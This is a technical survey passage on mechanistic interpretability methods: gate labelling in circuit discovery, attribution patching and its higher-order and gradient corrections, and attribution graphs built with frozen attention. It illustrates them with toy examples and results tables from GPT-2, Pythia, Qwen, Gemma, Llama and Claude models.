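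Chen and colleagues run both searches and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits should have about the same number of connections, because if the noising circuit is much larger, for example, many ADDER connections will be missing from the denoising circuit and will be mislabelled AND. To build one combined circuit with ACDC, Chen and colleagues add the KL increases from the two directions and compare the sum with the threshold.

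They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. The OR result is weak evidence, because the procedure labels a connection OR only if noising has already failed to select it. The AND result is more informative, since neither search directly measures the effect of removing a pair.

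The combined circuits were more complete on all three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and syntactic agreement (choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted"). Removing a combined circuit of 100 to 5,000 connections damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, which scores connections with gradients and misses OR gates entirely under noising.

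Combining the two directions also made the circuits more stable. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For ACDC circuits of 1,000 connections on IOI, the combined method lowered the average disagreement by 21.8 connections. Swapping one connection for another creates two disagreements, so this is about 11 swaps per circuit. For EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep by gradient descent, the reduction was 89.6. The method therefore corrects a fairly small amount of order dependence in ACDC.

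The gates also fit what was known about the IOI circuit. AND gates usually combined different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, measured by the change in KL divergence when a whole gate was replaced. This is encouraging for additive attribution, but the selection rule explains at least part of it. A connection counts as ADDER only if its noising and denoising effects are both large, and the two need not be similar. The name movers' connections to the output appear as an ADDER gate, even though Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect for one name mover that was almost nine times its noising effect.

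The classification also has no category for XOR. Changing either input of an XOR changes the output in both the clean and the corrupted run, and KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of the change. Both searches would therefore keep the connections, and the procedure would label one of the strongest possible interactions as additive. The test of removing two connections would reveal the error, because removing both inputs restores the original output.

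Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than ordinary noising circuits, and that their contribution is mainly theoretical. Edge attribution patching is an exception, since its circuits were clearly less faithful with noising alone. The general result follows from their analysis, because a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to be faithful. The other inputs matter when someone wants to remove a behaviour. *CLUE* (2025) applies the same gates to unlearning, which tries to delete specific knowledge from a trained model, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses them to study circuits in post-training.

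### One linear graph for every connection

Path patching and ACDC both require many patched runs. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, instead derive a graph of all the connections from a single ordinary run. They make two assumptions:

- Attention heads and MLPs both work as lookups. Each computes $\phi(S)U$, where the scores $S$ determine how strongly to select each of the values $U$. For a head, the entries are token positions. For an MLP, they are neurons.
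- Each component reads from the additive residual stream.

The scores into an MLP are then a sum of contributions from earlier components. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it is also a sum over earlier components if either the query or the key is held fixed. Holding the selections $\phi(S)$ at the values they had in the run makes the whole graph linear. The paper's algorithm, UNPACK, starts at the target logit and works backwards, dividing credit among the components that contributed to it.

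The paper's *interaction score* measures the strength of a connection, whereas "interaction" elsewhere in this text means a departure from additivity. The threshold example shows the difference. When two inputs of 1 reach $f_1$, UNPACK's rule gives each of them half of $f_1$'s output of 1, whether $f_1$ works as an AND or as an OR. Shapley values do the same.

To test the scores, Chen, Plaat and van Stein subtracted a component's vector from the input of all later attention heads, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much this damaged the model's text prediction. They used five models from Pythia, an open family of language models of different sizes. The table gives the average rank correlation between scores and damage within each layer.

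| Model | Components removed | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high for a method that needs no interventions. However, the test used only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, and a high correlation is easier to get this way than among components with similar scores. The test also removed only one component at a time. The results therefore support using the graph to rank components, but do not show that the scores of two components predict the damage from removing both.

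UNPACK also recovered connections that path patching had established. When layer-0 heads were excluded from the ranking, S-inhibition heads typically had the strongest influence on the name movers' queries but ranked only about tenth for their keys.

Leaving out layer 0 matters because its heads receive a lot of credit on any prompt. One of them supplied 13.9% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts, and 14.4% on matched prompts with no repeated name. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 supplied 4.4% on IOI prompts and 0.2% on the matched prompts. Only the duplicate-token head's share depends on the task, even though the layer-0 head's share is larger on IOI prompts. Telling the two heads apart requires a matched prompt, which UNPACK was meant to make unnecessary.

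## How accurate is the fast linear approximation to patching?

Attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of patching each component. The estimates are usually accurate for small activations, such as one head's output, and inaccurate for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Several corrections reduce the error, but even perfect scores for single components leave out the interactions between them.

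### One gradient for every component

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which is too slow for small components in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects together:

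1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and save every activation.
2. Run backpropagation once on one of the two prompts. This gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation.
3. For each component, multiply the change in its activation between the prompts by the slope, and sum over its entries.

Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

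The estimate is the first term of a Taylor expansion. If $M(a)$ is the output as a function of one activation $a$, and patching changes $a$ by $\delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = M'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

Suppose the output is $a^2$, and $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value changes the output by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of $2 \times 2 = 4$. The second-order term is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which accounts for the rest. Patching the clean value into the corrupted prompt changes the output by $-8$, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$.

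On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. This makes sense because a linear approximation works best for small changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for single connections and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the exact effects.

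### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter and then patch the top-scoring components exactly. Exact patching exposes any overestimates, so the serious errors occur when the filter misses important components. They identified two causes of these misses.

The first is saturation. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's attention score is 8 higher than the second's on the clean prompt and 8 lower on the corrupted one. Patching from clean to corrupted reduces the first position's attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.0003. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean scores, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only about 0.005. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys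 takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

The second source of error is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total almost zero. Blocking the gradient through a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation, so AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

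In Pythia-12B, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components. The correction for cancellation improved the rankings of a few badly ranked neurons, but it helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also give a statistical test for components that AtP\* has missed. It patches random subsets of the lower-ranked components and puts an upper limit on the largest effect among them. The test assumes that effects within a subset roughly add, so strong interactions could make the limit unreliable.

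### Changing the gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. An important connection can get a score near zero if the output is flat at the clean input, a failure that *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which borrows from Integrated Gradients and averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two inputs:

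$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. If $a$ in the example above is the input, five blends give an estimate of 7.2, much closer to 8 than the original estimate of 4. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes even more faithful.

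*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, an older attribution method. It treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. GELU, the activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$, and RelP treats that factor as a constant too. The coefficient for GELU is therefore $\Phi(x)$, the average slope between zero and $x$, instead of the slope at $x$.

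On IOI prompts with the names swapped, this raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. This is a large improvement, but correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores, and one very inaccurate component, such as the first MLP, could greatly lower it. Holding the attention weights constant also means that the scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend.

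Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, keep the gradient through the attention weights but modify it. They were concerned with a kind of redundancy inside a single head. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that both hold the value 1, and ignores a third that holds 0. Lowering one attention score shifts weight to the other position, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both scores drop. With $s_j$ as the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ as the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention score is

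$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

which is close to zero when all the positions with substantial weight carry similar information.

Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights out so that positions with different values count for more.
- It holds the normalisation scale constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply.

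Edin and colleagues justify halving the gradient estimate with an example in which an input $X = 3$ supplies both a query $4X$ and a key $5X$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. This works because the replacement value is zero. When $a$ goes from 1 to 3, $a^2$ increases by 8, but the gradient estimate is only 4, and halving it to 2 increases the error.

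GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting attention scores change together, so its estimates should differ from the effects of patching one component. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change, which may be false for some inputs and interventions.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a component with many entries, the second derivatives form a matrix $H$, called the Hessian, and the corrected estimate is

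$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

$H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only the *Hessian-vector product* (HVP) $H\delta$. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and a fixed $\delta$ gives this product. The remaining error is at most proportional to $\|\delta\|^3$, provided the second derivatives change smoothly along $\delta$.

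For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. This divides the upper bound on the remaining error by $K^2$. The table gives their errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Factual" means completing a factual sentence. Gemma and Llama are open models from Google and Meta.

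| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
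| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation. The function $1 - e^{-a}$ behaves the same way when $a$ goes from 0 to 3. The true change is 0.95, the first-order estimate is 3, and the one-step correction gives −1.5, which is further off and has the wrong sign. Five steps give 0.88.

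The error in Pythia-410M levelled off near 18%, although adding steps should eventually remove it. Zhang and Wang also averaged the gradient along each head's own path, which should converge to the exact effect, but the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Most of the error on the factual tasks also remained. Much of the remaining error probably comes from something other than a coarse approximation, but the paper does not identify the source.

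A *reliability score* compares the second-order term with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

The reliability score is 1 when $a$ goes from 1 to 3 in $a^2$, which correctly indicates an error as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest effect on IOI (0.765), but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

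The score is less reliable over all components. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score also can't save the work of computing a one-step correction, because computing the score already produces it. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

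### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network's output with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%.

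This comparison is unfair to the local explanation. If $f$ is the activation function and $z$ is its input, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f(z))\,f''(z) + M''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term, the local contribution, includes the downstream slope $M'$, but Zhang and Wang's local estimate uses only $f''(z)$. Since the downstream slope varies greatly between neurons, the correlation could be low even if all the curvature were local.

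Their other results suggest that local curvature matters a lot for neurons. The table gives the median relative error in Pythia-410M.

| Patched activation | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

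Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has exactly the same effect on the output. But estimating that effect linearly after the function instead of before it reduces the error from about 35% to 4%. This is why Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the function.

Zhang and Wang's conclusion fits attention heads better. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any curvature must come from later components. This also agrees with the earlier finding that removing GPT-2's LayerNorms did not make attribution patching more accurate.

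### Correcting an estimate or measuring the effect

Correcting the linear estimate for one component in isolation takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang describe a version that needs less compute. It changes all the activations together and uses a single Hessian-vector product to find each component's share of the correction. But this share includes half of the component's second-order interaction with every other component, so the corrected value no longer estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

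Correcting the linear approximation can take longer than patching exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, applying a four-step correction to 256 neurons in a layer took 132 seconds on the IOI task, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

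Their alternative, Guided-AP, uses the fact that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. For each layer, it patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates and adds their median error to the estimates for all the other neurons. It then patches the 192 neurons with the largest estimates. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the total error from 1.47% of the total effect to 0.95% and took 2.7 seconds per layer. Using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates reduced the error to 1.29%.

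Guided-AP can also learn each head's typical error from 50 prompts and use it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase probably occurred because the method mostly measures heads on prompts where their estimates are large, and the errors there may not be typical.

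### More accurate scores and better circuits

One use of accurate scores is choosing a good circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from a method's scores and measures how much of the model's performance they recover. The benchmark result can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections can outperform the full model. In the table, the results for the five-step correction are from Zhang and Wang, and the rest are from Edin and colleagues. Both Qwen columns are for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

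| Scores used to choose connections | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching has no approximation error, yet in Qwen it produced worse circuits than three of the four approximations. GIM produced the best circuits there, although its scores are often poor estimates of single effects. On Zhang and Wang's main measure, GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.71% on IOI in GPT-2 small. In a smaller comparison over all heads in Pythia-410M, however, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Building a circuit means ablating thousands of connections together, so scores that account for joint changes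 may well be more useful than accurate scores for single changes. But GIM's advantage largely disappears on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores. On that measure, GIM performs about as well as EAP-IG.

### The terms between components

Suppose the output is $ab$, and both $a$ and $b$ go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. On the corrupted prompt, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b = 0$, and all higher derivatives with respect to $a$ alone are also 0. The same is true for $b$. Every corrected score is therefore 0, however many terms or steps one uses. These scores are exactly right, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, although changing both raises it to 1.

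The second-order expansion for several components shows where the missing effect is. Treating each activation as a single number, the joint change is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

The corrected single scores add up to the first two sums. The third sum contains the interactions between pairs, which are the entire effect for $ab$. EAP-IG changes both inputs together, so it would give each input about 0.5, the same split as Integrated Gradients.

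Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that these cross terms are large in trained models. For each head in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, they compared the combined size of its cross terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) with the head's own second-order term. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Each head has 1,151 cross terms, so a ratio of 77.2 means that a typical (root-mean-square) cross term is about 2.3 times the head's own term. Many cross terms could cancel in a joint intervention, but correcting each head's own curvature omits them all.

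The number of cross terms grows with the square of the number of components, and Zhang and Wang state that the number of HVPs needed to measure them grows the same way. But one HVP per component should be enough, because an HVP for a change to component $i$ alone gives its cross terms with all the others. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so covering all pairs of heads would take 144 HVPs. For individual neurons, even storing the results becomes difficult, because the model's 36,864 neurons form about 680 million pairs.

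Even a complete set of pair terms describes only the curvature at the starting point, so it would miss a three-part AND such as $abc$ entirely.

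## What do attribution graphs leave out by holding attention fixed?

Attribution graphs leave out why attention heads attend where they do. A feature whose only role is to direct a head's attention has no connection in the graph, even if the model's answer depends on it. Researchers fix the attention patterns because this makes the connections between features exactly linear. The graph therefore describes a modified copy of the model, built for one prompt, in which the effects of earlier features on a later one add together. Attribution patching instead approximates a nonlinear model by its slope.

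### A copy of the model for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a *transcoder*, a wide network that predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using features that are mostly inactive. Theirs is a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

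$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

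Substituting the predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a *replacement model*. For the research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.) Small errors in early layers compound in later ones, so this model is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt:

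1. Run the original model on the prompt and record everything.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the recorded difference between the real output and the prediction.
3. Fix every attention weight at its recorded value.
4. Fix the normalisation scales too, as direct logit attribution does.

The result reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses.

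### Why the connections add

In the local replacement model, a feature $s$ writes its vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation $a_s$. Attention heads with fixed weights copy fixed fractions of this vector to other positions through linear maps, and the fixed scales multiply it by constants. A later feature $t$ then takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. Every step is linear, so $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the routes through heads and residual connections that do not pass through another feature. This product is the weight of the connection, or *edge*, from $s$ to $t$. The total input to $t$ before its threshold is

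$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

apart from a constant due to bias terms. The sum runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms.

The sum is exact only for the recorded prompt, because a different prompt would change the attention weights, the scales and the error terms. An intervention on the same prompt can also make it inexact. Suppose an MLP's output in some direction is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, so the error term is 2. If removing an earlier feature lowers the real output to 5 and the prediction to 4, the local replacement model still adds the error term of 2 and gives 6 instead of 5. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away.

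*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same construction for image generators and states that the whole graph is linear only while the set of active features also stays fixed. Interactions can therefore still arise at a feature's threshold, as in the path patching example. The edge weights from two inputs can be the same whether the feature needs both inputs or only one.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=", features for a number ending in 6 and features for a number ending in 9 both feed "lookup" features, which need the two inputs together. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal values. This suppressed the lookup features and the later features for sums ending in 5, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The features for the approximate size of the sum were mostly unaffected.

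The additive input also explains why the model needs lookup features. A feature that detects any pair summing to 5 would have to respond to 1+4 and 2+3 but not to 1+3 or 2+4. The first two pairs contain the same numbers as the last two, so both sets give the feature the same total input. If the inputs from both correct pairs exceed the threshold, the input from at least one incorrect pair must exceed it too.

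### A missing edge

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the attention heads attended to "Sally" instead of some other word. As described earlier, induction heads find "Sally" by matching the current word, "Aunt", with the word that preceded "Sally".

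A simplified attention head shows how the explanation disappears when attention is held fixed. Suppose the head can attend to ten positions, and only the value at "Sally" raises the output, by 1 per unit of attention. The attention score for "Sally" is $5qk$, where $q$ is a query feature meaning "the current word is Aunt" and $k$ is a key feature meaning "the previous word was Aunt". Both features are 1, so "Sally" has a score of 5, while the other nine positions have a score of 0. The softmax then puts $e^5/(e^5+9) = 0.94$ of the attention on "Sally".

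| Feature removed | Actual output | Output with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The value on "Sally" | 0 | 0 |
| Query feature | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Key feature | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Query and key features | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The graph gives the value feature an edge of 0.94 and the other two features no edge through this head. The edges sum correctly to the output, but removing either of the other two features lowers the output by 0.84. Removing both also lowers it by 0.84, so the two features form an AND.

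Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. A graph can also miss only part of the computation. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows the first letters of the last three words contributing to the answer. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

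### Attributing attention scores to pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain the attention scores. A head's score before the softmax is a product of the stream $x_q$ at the position that attends and the stream $x_k$ at the position it attends to. Writing each stream as a sum of feature vectors, $u_i$ and $v_j$, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, gives

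$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. In the example above, the whole score of 5 belongs to the pair, since either feature alone gives 0. Splitting it into 2.5 for each feature would repeat the problem with Shapley values. As long as the normalisation scales stay fixed, the score is linear in each side, so it has no terms for three or more features. But with 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 pair terms, which Kamath and colleagues sort by size.

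Kamath and colleagues also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth, as in path patching, so they draw edges only between adjacent layers. To do this, they train a *sparse autoencoder* at every layer, which describes the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a simple sum over one layer's heads, and each head's share is its *head loading*. But edges through MLPs are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues estimate them with gradients, so these edges may be accurate only very close to the original prompt.

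In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward appeared to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only from the key side of these heads. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

The clearest case of an interaction is the model's response when asked whether a banana is yellow or, in a separate prompt, red. It correctly answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, features on "banana" contributed to the answer, and the particular features did not clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which attention heads carried them. Yellow and banana together raised the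 scores of heads that led to "Yes" and lowered the scores of heads that led to "No". Red and banana did the opposite. No single number for the banana features could represent this. Replacing yellow with red only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

For the World War II question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on 1945. Part of their attention score came from a constant in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They do so more strongly in a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

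Explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention either, because positions compete in the softmax. If a second position in the toy example also had a score of 5, the attention on "Sally" would fall from 0.94 to 0.49, even though the score for "Sally" hadn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between words as well as on the features in the stream.

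Later work makes attention easier to include in the graph. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and lists the feature pairs that direct each attention feature. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced the release in April. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining individual heads, which Anthropic published in May.

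Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In ten graphs, reaching 90% of the total attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model, and 16.1 times fewer combinations of a head and two positions. This leaves far fewer attention scores to explain, but explaining them still requires pair terms in the graph.

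### Predicting interventions on the real model

To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. But they kept attention patterns fixed in these tests too, so the result doesn't measure the error from leaving out attention. Fixing attention also nearly guarantees that the tests will confirm the direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the informative part of such a test is whether the effect continues correctly through a chain of several features.

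Longer chains were much less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the resulting shifts in the two models one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation scales cause much of the error in size. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the model's answer, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

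In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) let attention patterns change when they intervened on features. On prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed Gemma-2-2B's groups of features for one state and amplified the corresponding groups for another. This changed the answer to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and only 18.9% for painters.

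These success rates are for the best of several attempts, since Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and adjusted the amplification when a swap failed. The random features were also given repeated attempts, so the difference is still convincing. It shows that the groups control the answer, but not that the edge weights are accurate. The combinations also give a rough test of additivity. If the groups for the city, state and capital all helped and their effects added, changing all three should always work best, but it did so in only 15% of cases.

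### Influence from error terms

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output. (It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.) The *replacement score* is the share of the output's influence that one can trace back to the input tokens through features. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% from the tokens and 20% from another error term. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

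For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Paths through the single-layer transcoders are usually longer, so errors can enter at more points.

The share of influence outside the explanation rises further when researchers simplify a graph to make it readable. Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic grouping for the Dallas prompt with a human annotation of the same graph. The human version used 21 features and had a replacement score of 0.30, so 70% of the influence was outside the explanation. The automatic version scored 0.53 but needed 458 features.

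Unusual inputs and changes to the model can also increase the error. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits one fact in a model and then reuses the original model's transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so someone who checked only the completeness score could easily miss the damage.

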